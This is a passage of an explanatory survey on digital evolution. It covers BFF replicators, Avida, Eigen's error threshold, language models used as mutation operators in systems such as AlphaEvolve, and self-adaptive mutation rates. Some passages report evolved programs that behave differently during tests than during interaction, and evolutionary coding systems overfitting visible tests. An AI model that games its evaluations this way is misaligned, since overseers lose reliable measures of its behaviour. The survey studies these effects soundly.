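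Knierim and colleagues defined a merger as copying a run of two or more bytes that had not been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so each string of bytes has a family tree. They limited either the depth of this tree or the number of different parents in it. When an interaction exceeded the limit, the computer cancelled it and restored both programs. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later when the limit was as low as two. Even when copying was forbidden and programs could only add one to a byte or subtract one from it, 40% of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. However, the limits did prevent replicators from taking over.

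Replicators can therefore arise in BFF without mergers. Knierim and colleagues still think biological evolution makes powerful use of recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different organisms, but they no longer consider BFF's interactions a good model of it.

### Replicators that also do arithmetic

Once replicators exist, they can evolve further. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) has replicators compute polynomials as well as copy themselves. The experiment uses the instruction set of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor, and 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. The programs are divided among 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial, from 2n up to cubics such as n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs need a loop of additions to compute anything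 beyond the linear polynomials.

Before a program interacts, the computer tests it on three random inputs between 0 and 15. A program that fails interacts with probability 0.3. A program that passes interacts with probability 1 − 0.3k/512, where k is the average number of steps it used and 512 is the maximum. This probability is 0.97 for a program that averages 50 steps and 0.7 for the slowest possible one. During an interaction, the two programs share a tape and the code runs, as in BFF.

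Passing the test gives a program more chances to run next to a partner, which help only if the program can copy itself. But people chose the polynomials and the reward for solving them, as they do with Avida's logic functions, so the BFF soup is the clearer example of programs persisting without a score.

Cicala and colleagues generally ran each setting 100 times, for a million epochs. Self-replicators consistently emerged from the random bytes, and many also came to solve their niche's polynomial.

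The first replicators to dominate were long chains of paired "load" and "push" instructions, which copy two bytes at a time. These chains fill all 32 bytes and leave no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as the replicators spread. They were later replaced by a second type that uses the Z80's block-copy instruction, LDIR, which copies a whole stretch of memory by itself. A working version needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for solving the polynomial.

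LDIR replicators also took over when there was no polynomial to solve, but more slowly. They survive mutation better, probably because a random change hits one of their four essential bytes only one time in eight. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, programs evolved a longer loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. This loop reliably replaced the load-and-push chains when there were polynomials to solve, but without polynomials the replacement was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

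Cicala and colleagues tried eight sizes of penalty for running time, with 100 runs each. Higher penalties led to shorter execution, mostly because programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs halted early during the test but not during interaction. They did this simply by branching on whether one of the processor's registers was zero. That register holds the input during the test, which is usually nonzero, but always holds zero during an interaction. Some programs used the same register to skip their copying code during the test, where copying takes steps and achieves nothing.

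Solving the harder polynomials depended on contact between niches. Normally, 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, so a program that evolved in one niche could spread into another. In 200 runs without this contact, programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Raising the share to 50% also led to fewer solutions. Giving the whole population a single polynomial didn't help either, even though 32 times as many programs were then working on it. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

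Cicala and colleagues traced, across 2,000 runs, which solved niches had passed replicating programs to other niches. Programs that solved hard polynomials often had ancestors from particular easier niches. They then trained whole populations on one polynomial after another. An order taken from these family trees (2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, n³ + n² + n) worked markedly better on quadratics and cubics than the more obvious n, n², n³. However, the tracing shows which niches a lineage passed through, and the code that solved the final polynomial may have come from somewhere else.

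Having to copy themselves made the programs worse at arithmetic. In a control experiment, the simulator copied programs exactly, which freed all 32 bytes for arithmetic. Over 2,000 runs of each system, the control programs solved quadratics more than 96% of the time on average, compared with roughly 50–60% for self-copying programs. The control programs solved cubics 21–31% of the time, and the self-copying programs 4–7%.

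### What persistence required

Nothing in the BFF soup rewarded programs for persisting. At the start, the soup did not meet the conditions for natural selection, because random programs don't produce offspring that resemble them. Heredity began with the first replicator. From then on, code that copied itself reliably became common because it overwrote code that didn't. This is good evidence that selection for persistence can begin without a designed goal, a fitness function or a hand-written ancestor.

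The designers still supplied a great deal. The computer runs every program automatically, the language has a copy instruction, and each program may write over its partner. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, note that the interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions, stays fixed throughout. Chemistry has no such ready-made machinery. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, points out that it would be nearly impossible for a simple chemical machine even to find the matching bracket at the other end of a BFF loop.

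Fischbacher also argues that, contrary to a common assumption, the fastest replicator need not drive out the rest. He imagines two mirror-image molecules, each of which acts as a template for copies of itself. If the molecules can also break down again, the mixture ends up with equal amounts of both, regardless of which was more common at first.

As agents, these programs are extremely limited. A BFF program has no senses, its only memory is its own bytes, and it runs only when the computer pairs it with another program. The most capable program that Cicala and colleagues describe came from an extended experiment with 64 niches. It computes n⁶ + n² + n, which is impressive for 32 bytes of code but is still a single fixed calculation.

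Random search also cannot produce much more capable programs, because longer sequences are far less likely to appear by chance. A particular sequence of four bytes appears about once in 4 billion random tries, and a particular sequence of 25 bytes about once in 10⁶⁰. Any agent complex enough to plan would have to evolve in small steps from simpler ones or get its abilities in some other way. Language-model agents get their abilities from training, so how easily replicators appear among random bytes does not indicate how likely such an agent is to copy itself.

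## What mutation can and cannot discover

Selection can only act on the variants that mutation supplies, so how a system mutates its agents limits which survival strategies can evolve.

### Ways to change a genome

If the genome is a string of bits, mutation usually flips each bit with a small probability, often 1/L for a string of L bits. At that rate, each copy has one flip on average, and about 37% of copies are unchanged. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it is. If four bits encode a number from 0 to 15, flipping the last bit changes the number by 1 and flipping the first changes it by 8. Some changes of 1 take more than one flip, and getting from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) takes four.

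If the genome consists of real numbers, the computer adds a small random amount to each, usually drawn from a bell curve whose width sets the typical step. Small steps are good for fine-tuning, while large steps reach further but usually make the agent worse. Dees and Bahar (2010), in *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, put a hard limit on the step. Each simulated organism is a pair of numbers, and an offspring's numbers fall at random in the range between its parents' values, extended by a maximum mutation size. When organisms with different maximum sizes competed, those with intermediate sizes survived.

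The same method works for the connection weights of neural networks. Some systems also add or remove neurons and connections. A new connection can start with a weight of zero, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged until later mutations adjust the weight.

Mutations of program code replace, insert or delete instructions. In the 2003 Avida study *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave each copied instruction a 0.25% chance of turning into a different one. Each copied genome also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For their 50-instruction ancestor, these rates add up to an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. Occasionally a genome also divided unevenly, which deleted or duplicated several instructions at once. If a program is a tree of nested expressions, a mutation can replace a whole branch with a new random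 one.

When a change to code has any effect, it is usually harmful. Changing a connection weight by 1% usually changes a neural network's behaviour only slightly, but an instruction can't be changed by a small amount. Instructions also depend on each other's results, so changing one can disrupt others. Lenski and colleagues took an Avida organism with 60 instructions and replaced each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 of the 60 cases, the organism lost its most complex function. Changes to unused code have no effect, so most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral, and a small fraction are beneficial.

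### Fitness landscapes

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Each possible genome is a location, the height there is the rate at which the genome reproduces, and its neighbours are the genomes one mutation away. An Avida genome of 50 instructions has 1,250 neighbours that differ by one substitution (50 positions times 25 alternatives), out of about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ genomes of that length.

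Populations tend to climb because higher genomes leave more copies. They can get stuck on a low peak if all its neighbours are lower, even when a much higher peak is only two mutations away. The low ground between the two peaks is called a valley.

In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, mutation was far less likely to cross a fitness valley that required two substitutions at once than to make a single substitution. A particular substitution at a particular position occurred in about 1 of every 10,000 copies, so a population of 3,600 produced it roughly every three generations. Two particular substitutions occurred together in about 1 of every 100 million copies. Each population had very roughly 57 million births, so a given pair might never appear in the same copy.

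A pair of changes is much easier to acquire if the first is neutral, meaning that it does not affect fitness. Organisms with the first change then reproduce as successfully as the others, and any of their descendants can acquire the second. A series of neutral changes can lead a population to genotypes very different from the original, from which a single mutation can produce different variants. Even a harmful first change can be followed by the second if some of its carriers' descendants survive long enough to acquire it.

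A higher mutation rate makes jumps across fitness valleys more common, but it also damages more of the other copies. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) found that when the mutation rate can evolve on a rugged landscape, it ends up too low for the best long-term results.

The fitness landscape is a simplification, since a genome's fitness can change as the population changes. In Tierra, a program that was easy to exploit became much less successful once parasites were common.

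### Stepping stones in Avida

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know how a function that needs many instructions can evolve when most changes to code are harmful. They chose EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 where they agree and a 0 where they differ. Avida has only one logic instruction, *nand*, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write has 19 instructions and no code for copying itself.

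"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" describes an experiment in which 50 populations of digital organisms started from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Performing EQU, a function that compares two inputs bit by bit and reports which bits match, multiplied an organism's processor speed by 32. Eight simpler functions multiplied it by between 2 and 16. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

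In a control experiment with another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved. These populations tried more genomes than those in the main experiment, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and reproduced faster. With 0 successes in 50, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%, which is still far below the 46% in the main experiment.

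No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. The researchers ran 36 other versions of the experiment, each with ten populations and no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), including at least one in every version.

Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could trace the complete ancestry of EQU in one population. It appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 reduced it. The 110th step disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers undid this change in the first organism that performed EQU, it lost the function, so the lineage had crossed a fitness valley. They found that EQU also depended on a harmful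 previous step in two other populations.

In 19 of the 23 populations, the final change was a single mutation, but it completed a mechanism that needed a median of 28 instructions. Many of those instructions had evolved for other functions. In the lineage described above, 22 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed were also necessary for simpler functions. The final mutation often damaged simpler functions, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

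Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and the control experiment supports that reply. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are rewarded, but not how often suitable intermediate stages exist in a world without a designed list of rewards.

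The rewards also had to be large. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011), who are sceptical of the standard explanation of biological complexity, gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size. They counted a function as evolved if at least half of the population could perform it at the end. With Avida's usual rewards, an average of 8.6 evolved. When each reward raised fitness by 7.5% or less, none evolved, and populations that already had the functions lost them. At around 20%, about half of the functions did.

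Nelson and Sanford attribute these failures mainly to genetic drift, the random changes in frequency that occur when some organisms reproduce more by luck. But by the rule of thumb they cite, drift in a population of 3,600 should dominate only when an advantage is smaller than about 0.014%. A better explanation is that mutations destroyed the functions faster than a small reward could spread them.

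### How much a genome can hold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how copying errors limit the length of a genome. The simplest version of his model compares a fast copier, A, with slower rivals.

1. A has a genome of length L and makes s copies in the time a rival makes one.
2. Each position has a probability u of a copying error, so the chance that the whole genome is copied perfectly is (1 − u)^L.
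3. A therefore leaves s(1 − u)^L perfect copies for every copy a rival leaves.
4. A persists if this number is above 1. If it is below 1, A becomes rarer relative to its rivals every generation and disappears.

Taking logarithms of s(1 − u)^L > 1 gives L < ln s / −ln(1 − u). This upper limit on L is called the error threshold. With s = 10 and u = 0.01, it is 2.3026 / 0.01005, or about 229.

A becomes rare well before it disappears. If A's share of the population is x, the population grows by a factor of sx + (1 − x) per generation, while A grows by a factor of s(1 − u)^L. When x stops changing, these factors are equal, so x = (s(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s − 1).

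| Genome length | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect copies of A per rival copy | A's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.3 | 4% |
| 229 | 10% | 1.001 | 0.01% |
| 230 | 9.9% | 0.99 | 0 |

Copying faster helps surprisingly little. Raising s from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, to 458. Halving the error rate has almost the same effect.

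The calculation depends on several assumptions, many of which Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, discuss:

- Any error costs A its entire advantage. If half of the positions don't matter, the limit applies only to the other half, and the genome can be twice as long.
- All rivals copy at the same speed, and A's faulty copies become rivals. Crossing the threshold means that slower copiers replace A. This is different from extinction, which happens when no type leaves enough offspring to replace itself.
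- No mutation turns a rival back into A. If this happens even occasionally, A becomes very rare above the threshold but never disappears completely.
- The population is infinite. In a finite one, A can also die out by bad luck, and *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* gives formulas in which the threshold falls at a lower error rate.
- Errors are independent and equally likely at every position, organisms do not exchange genetic material, and A's advantage does not depend on how common it is.

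The formula also applies to a single function, with L as the number of instructions the function needs and s as the advantage it provides. Nelson and Sanford's organisms began with 100 instructions and averaged 0.85 mutations per generation, or about 0.0085 per instruction. At that rate, a reward of 7.5% can maintain a function of at most eight instructions. A function that needs 28, the median for EQU in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, requires a reward of about 27%. These rough figures agree well with what Nelson and Sanford observed. Bacteria copy their genomes far more accurately, so they can keep much smaller improvements. Nelson and Sanford mention a mutation in *E. coli* that raised fitness by only 1.4% and took over within 2,000 generations.

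### Survival of the flattest

A genome that copies slowly can outcompete one that copies faster if fewer of its mutations are harmful. In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) compare two strains. Each strain's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable, and the strain with the higher growth rate wins.

Suppose strain A copies itself 1.1 times as fast as strain B, but 40% of mutations are fatal to A's offspring and only 20% to B's. With an average of μ mutations per copy, the shares of offspring that survive are e^(−0.4μ) for A and e^(−0.2μ) for B. The strains grow equally fast when 1.1e^(−0.4μ) = e^(−0.2μ), which gives μ = ln 1.1 / 0.2, or about 0.48. A outgrows B below this mutation rate, and B outgrows A above it. If A copied itself 1.5 times as fast as B, B would outgrow A only above about 2 mutations per copy.

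On a fitness landscape, A sits on a high, narrow peak, so most of its mutant offspring are much less fit. B's peak is lower but flatter, so its mutants are nearly as fit as B itself. The name "survival of the flattest" comes from this picture.

Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested the prediction in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common type from the low-mutation population copied more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster copier won at low rates and the slower one won at high rates. In two pairs, the type that lost at high rates could copy more than ten times as fast as the winner.

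The researchers chose the pairs with the largest differences in speed, which made the test harder for the slow copiers. Wilke and Adami did not know exactly what makes a digital genome robust. Robustness also evolved when genome length was fixed, so it does not require extra unused code. Redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions seem to contribute. Wilke and Adami also reported that, as of 2003, nobody had clearly shown the effect in viruses.

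A strain that copies itself more slowly can take over even when it starts as a single mutant. Wilke and Adami report calculations in which this is possible only if the mutant's descendants, including their own mutants, will eventually outgrow the established strain. The mutant's own copying speed has little influence on its chances. Robustness to mutation is therefore a survival strategy that benefits a lineage, though it can make each individual copy itself more slowly.

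### Language models as the mutation operator

The mutations described so far do not depend on what the code does. A language model can instead read a program and write a changed version of it. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) argued that models trained on code would make good mutation operators because their training data includes successive versions of programs, so they can approximate the changes a human programmer would be likely to make. The project combined such a model with MAP-Elites, a form of quality-diversity search that keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. Together they generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which produces a walking robot in the Sodarace simulation.

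Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the idea to open scientific problems. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop.

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of programs, along with other programs as inspiration.
3. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
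4. The model replies with blocks of code to replace and new code to put in their place.
5. The system applies the changes, runs and scores the new program, and stores promising results in the database.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of model outputs, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of outputs from a small model to evolve a single function of up to 10–20 lines. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

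*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which also uses AlphaEvolve, contrasts the model's changes with "random character flips". The model can write valid code, take account of the parent program's logic and make several changes that work only together. AlphaEvolve's improved search program for matrix multiplication took 15 mutations, which altered its optimiser, its starting values and the quantity it minimises. Random edits would almost never produce such a consistent set of changes. On a fitness landscape, a single mutation by a language model can cross a valley that would trap an Avida population.

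The error threshold also matters much less here. In Avida, a good program survives only through copies that may contain errors. AlphaEvolve can keep the original in its database, so a bad mutation wastes an evaluation but doesn't destroy the original.

The model's knowledge comes from its earlier training. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve, unlike some related methods, does not train the model on the target problem. Novikov and colleagues found that better models give better results. According to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), the prompt is AlphaEvolve's only means of steering the search. Some later systems therefore retrieve specialist knowledge and add it to the prompt.

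Relying on a model's knowledge may also narrow the search, because the model tends to propose what its training makes likely. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four such systems with five language models. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to the algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

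Ordinary tuning could replace much of the later evolution on the mathematical tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

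This is stronger evidence of inefficiency than of narrowing, because the study did not compare the models with random mutation, which also repeats discarded changes and spends a lot of time on small adjustments. The researchers also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the originals. The models can clearly vary the code, though it is uncertain how different the underlying ideas are.

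Several systems are designed to keep the search broad. *CodeEvolve* (2025) divides the population into "islands" that evolve partly separately. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) keeps suboptimal programs as stepping stones and combines ideas from different branches. It also rejects some proposals before evaluating them, so it needs fewer evaluations.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents more control over the search. The agents decide which earlier programs to study, when to test their work and what notes to leave for each other. One task was to speed up low-level code that originally took 147,734 processor cycles. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.6.

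| System | Evaluations that improved the best score | Best result (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve | 12 of 363 (3%) | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1,350 |
| CORAL, four agents | 54 of 596 (9%) | 1,103 |

The previous best result was 1,363 cycles. The percentages exaggerate the difference in the quality of proposals, because CORAL's agents can test a program and discard it before submitting it for evaluation. But CORAL's final results were also better.

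Selection is still necessary with all of these operators. Even a capable model's proposals usually fail to improve on the best program so far, and the system finds out which ones do by running them. Selection also lets improvements accumulate. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the other edits were on branches that contributed nothing to it.

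The test also determines what counts as an improvement. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored each system's successive best programs for competitive programming problems on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their programs improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's hidden score rose by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its visible score improved.

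AlphaEvolve and the successors described here use a written scoring function. Their programs do not copy themselves or compete for the resources they need to keep running, although the Digital Red Queen project has used a language model to evolve programs that fight each other in Core War. AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well or differ usefully from the others in its database, so a program gains no advantage from protecting its own existence unless doing so raises its score.

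## Self-adaptation and how it differs from self-improvement

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose the size or rate of mutations before the run and never changed it. No single setting is ideal for a whole run, so it can instead be adjusted by a fixed rule or included in the genome and allowed to evolve. Letting it evolve is called self-adaptation. Some recent AI agents rewrite the code they use to produce their own successors. This is self-improvement because the agents choose what to change, although self-adaptation and self-improvement can overlap.

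### The one-fifth rule

In the 1960s, students at the Technical University of Berlin used random changes to design physical objects, such as low-drag shapes in a wind tunnel. According to Beyer and Schwefel's *Evolution strategies* (2002), the method had only two rules: make small random changes to every variable at once, and keep the new design unless it is worse than the old one.

Progress depends heavily on the step size, which is the typical size of a change. On a smooth fitness landscape, about half of all very small steps are improvements, but each gains almost nothing. Very large steps nearly always overshoot. Progress is fast only in a band between these extremes. Ingo Rechenberg, a pioneer of the method, called this band the evolution window.

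Rechenberg calculated that progress is fastest when about 27% of mutations succeed on a bowl-shaped function and about 18% in a narrow corridor. Because these problems are very different, he proposed a success rate of one in five as a compromise for general use.

1. Keep the step size fixed for a number of generations and count how many mutations are improvements.
2. If more than one fifth are, divide the step size by a factor a, usually between 0.85 and 1, which makes it larger.
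3. If fewer than one fifth are, multiply the step size by a, which makes it smaller.
4. Go back to step 1.

With a = 0.85, a search in which 9 of 30 mutations succeed raises its step size from 1 to about 1.18.

The rule relies on small enough steps succeeding more than a fifth of the time. Where they don't, it keeps shrinking the step size and the search stalls. The rule does not fit the definition of self-adaptation used here, because the step size applies to the whole search and no agent inherits it, though some authors do call it self-adaptation.

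### A step size in every genome

In the 1970s Hans-Paul Schwefel put the step size into the genome. Each agent then consists of a candidate solution x, which is a list of N numbers, and its own step size σ. An offspring gets both from its parent with random changes:

σ′ = σ · exp(τ N(0,1))

x′ = x + σ′ N(0,I)

Here N(0,1) is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and N(0,I) is a list of N such numbers, one for each entry of x. The constant τ controls how quickly step sizes can change. Beyer and Schwefel suggest 1/√N as a first guess.

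Multiplying σ by a random factor keeps it positive and makes doubling it as likely as halving it. Multiplication also suits bowl-shaped functions, where the best step size is proportional to the distance from the lowest point. A search that gets 10% closer each generation should therefore also shrink its steps by 10%.

Suppose the task is to make x₁² + x₂² as small as possible. The parent is at (3, 4), so its score is 25, and its step size is 1. With two variables, τ is about 0.71. The parent has four offspring:

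| Offspring | Random draw for σ | New σ | Random draws for x | New position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.03 | −0.5, −1.0 | (1.99, 1.97) | 7.8 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.49 | −0.5, −1.0 | (2.75, 3.51) | 19.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.0, 0.2 | (4.42, 4.28) | 37.9 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.81 | −0.8, 0.4 | (2.35, 4.32) | 24.2 |

A has the lowest score, so it becomes the next parent and passes on its position and its step size of 2.03. A and B moved in the same direction, and A did better only because its step was larger.

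A was also lucky. If its draws for x had been 0.5 and 1.0, its score would have been 52.4, the worst of the four. One generation is a noisy test of a step size, so a good step size scores better only on average. A is now 2.8 units from the lowest point, so an offspring with a smaller step size will probably do better in the next generation.

The step size σ has no direct effect on an agent's score, which depends only on x. But each survivor carries the step size that produced its position, so step sizes that often lead to good positions are copied more often. This works only if the algorithm changes σ first and then uses the new value to change x. In the opposite order, selection would keep or discard step sizes that no agent had yet used.

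Schwefel's version also discards every parent after one generation, even one that is better than all its offspring. This can lose the best solution so far, but it helps correct the step size. When steps are much too large, nearly all offspring are worse than their parent. With the parent gone, the least bad offspring survive, and these tend to have smaller steps. If about one mutation in five succeeds, Beyer and Schwefel recommend at least five offspring per parent, because with fewer, selection favours small steps that succeed more often but achieve less.

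### Step sizes that shrink or grow too much

Self-adaptation can fail because selection acts on immediate results, which Beyer and Schwefel call "opportunism". A search may settle on small steps because they bring quick gains nearby, and then be unable to leave a mediocre solution.

Rudolph (1999), in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, proved that a search can get stuck in this way forever. The proof uses a function with two valleys. The search sits at the bottom of the shallower valley and can improve only by jumping straight into the deeper one. Each failure shrinks the step size by a constant factor, which lowers the chance of success so quickly that even infinitely many attempts do not guarantee escape.

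For example, suppose the search is at 0 and only points between 5 and 7 are better. The step size starts at 3 and shrinks by 15% after each failure. The chance of escape is 3.8% on the first attempt, 2.2% on the second and 0.07% on the fifth. The chance of ever escaping is about 7%. If the step size stayed at 3, the search would escape after 26 attempts on average.

The proof covers methods that resemble the one-fifth rule and keep the parent unless an offspring is better, but not Schwefel's method. Rudolph also notes that such rules can still be useful in practice. A search without self-adaptation may be certain to find the best solution eventually, but it could take longer than any computer can run. A search that adapts its steps closes in much faster once it reaches a good valley, so several runs from different starting points are often enough.

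Schwefel's method can make the opposite error. Doubling and halving are equally likely, but the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. Omeradzic and Beyer, in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* (2024), show that the random factor averages exp(τ²/2), which is slightly more than 1. The bias builds up in a common version of the method, where each generation starts from the average position and step size of the survivors. With N = 100 variables and τ = 1/√(2N), the bias is only 0.25% per generation, but if selection doesn't counteract it, the step size grows about twelvefold in 1,000 generations.

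Omeradzic and Beyer ran the method on the Rastrigin function, which is shaped like a bowl covered with a regular pattern of dents. With 20 variables and deep dents, none of 100 runs reached the lowest point. The step size stopped falling, and the population stayed at a constant distance from that point. They then replaced the random factor with 1 + τN(0,1), which averages exactly 1, and all 100 runs succeeded.

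The unbiased version has problems too. It often settled in a dent when the dents were deeper or closer together. The bias can be useful because larger steps can carry a search out of a poor region and make real improvements easier to distinguish from noise.

### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Clune and colleagues studied whether natural selection in Avida would find the mutation rate that works best in the long run. To measure that rate, they evolved populations of 3,600 organisms for about 15,000 generations, each at one of 15 fixed rates from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation. Every genome had 100 instructions, and each rate had 50 runs. Final fitness was highest at a rate of 4.641, at which only about 1% of offspring have no mutations.

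They then gave each organism its own inherited mutation rate. Whenever an organism reproduced, the rate had a 50% chance of changing by a small random factor, drawn in essentially the same way as in Schwefel's method. Fifty populations started at a rate of 10 and another fifty at 0.001.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (log₁₀) | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
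| Fixed at 4.641 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving from 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving from 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

Each rewarded logic function doubled an organism's speed, so the last column gives a rough idea of how many functions the populations had acquired. Fitness at the best fixed rate was about seven billion times as high as in the more successful group with evolving rates.

From both starting points, the rates ended far below 4.641. Those that started at 10 fell past the best value, and those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed below a hundredth of it. Clune and colleagues also tried a different ancestor, different numbers of rewarded functions and environments that changed over time. They even made increases in the mutation rate up to 1.6 times as likely as decreases, but the rates still evolved too low in every test.

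Their explanation is that harmful mutations immediately reduce the number of successful offspring, while useful ones may take many generations to appear. The runs with fixed rates fit this explanation. Before generation 50, populations with the lowest rate were the fittest. A rate of about 2.2 was then best until roughly generation 230, after which 4.641 was best.

To test the explanation, the researchers set up competitions between two types of organism that differed only in their mutation rates. One type had the best long-term rate and the other did not mutate. In all 50 runs, the type that did not mutate drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations, although it could never improve. Types with rates of 1.0 and 2.154 also won all 50 of their contests against the type with a rate of 4.641, in fewer than 800 generations.

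If the problem comes from the delay before useful mutations appear, wide fitness valleys should make it worse. Clune and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Avida in which the number of copies of one instruction determined an organism's fitness. Every 300 generations, the environment switched between favouring many copies and favouring few. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value, and these populations did slightly better than those with the best fixed rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell.

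In one set of contests, all organisms started on the near side of a valley, and a type with a rate of 0.06 took over in 24 of 250 runs against a type with the best rate of 0.24. Starting a single organism of the 0.24 type on the far side removed the delay, and the low-rate type then never took over.

A low-rate type gets another chance to win after every change of environment, and each success makes the next more likely, so 24 wins in 250 may be enough to explain why the rates ended so low. A population that mutates less takes longer to cross the valley, which gives even lower rates more time to spread.

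A low mutation rate is therefore a survival strategy that protects a lineage in the short term but leaves it less able to improve. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often work better than self-adaptation on complex problems, though the right rate depends on the problem. Beyer and Schwefel describe another remedy, in which populations with different settings evolve separately for many generations before they are compared, so that the comparison reflects each setting's long-term value.

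### Learning within a lifetime

Agents can also learn during their lives without altering what they pass on. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that this learning could still influence the direction of evolution. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of this influence, known as the Baldwin effect, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each individual in the model has a neural network with 20 connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection and makes it right from birth, wrong from birth or learnable. In the first generation of 1,000 individuals, about half of the genes make their connection learnable, a quarter make it right and a quarter make it wrong. An individual has 1,000 attempts to guess its learnable connections at random, and it stops once all 20 are right. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000,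 where n is the number of attempts it has left.

Without learning, evolution would have almost nothing to work with. Only one combination in 1,048,576 is right, and an individual with 19 right connections does no better than one with none. With learning, about 3 individuals in 1,000 have no wrong genes in the first generation, so they can succeed by guessing. Those with more right connections at birth succeed sooner and have higher fitness:

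| Learnable connections, with all others right | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 19.7 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

Over the following generations, genes that set connections correctly from birth spread through the population. Individuals did not pass on what they learned through their genes, so their offspring had to start guessing again. Learning affected evolution only by raising the fitness of partly correct genomes, which turned an isolated peak in the fitness landscape into a slope.

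Many genes remained learnable at the end. This makes sense because going from ten learnable connections to nine raises fitness by almost half, while going from five to four raises it by less than 2%. The model is also unusually favourable to learning, since an individual recognises the right combination as soon as it finds it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

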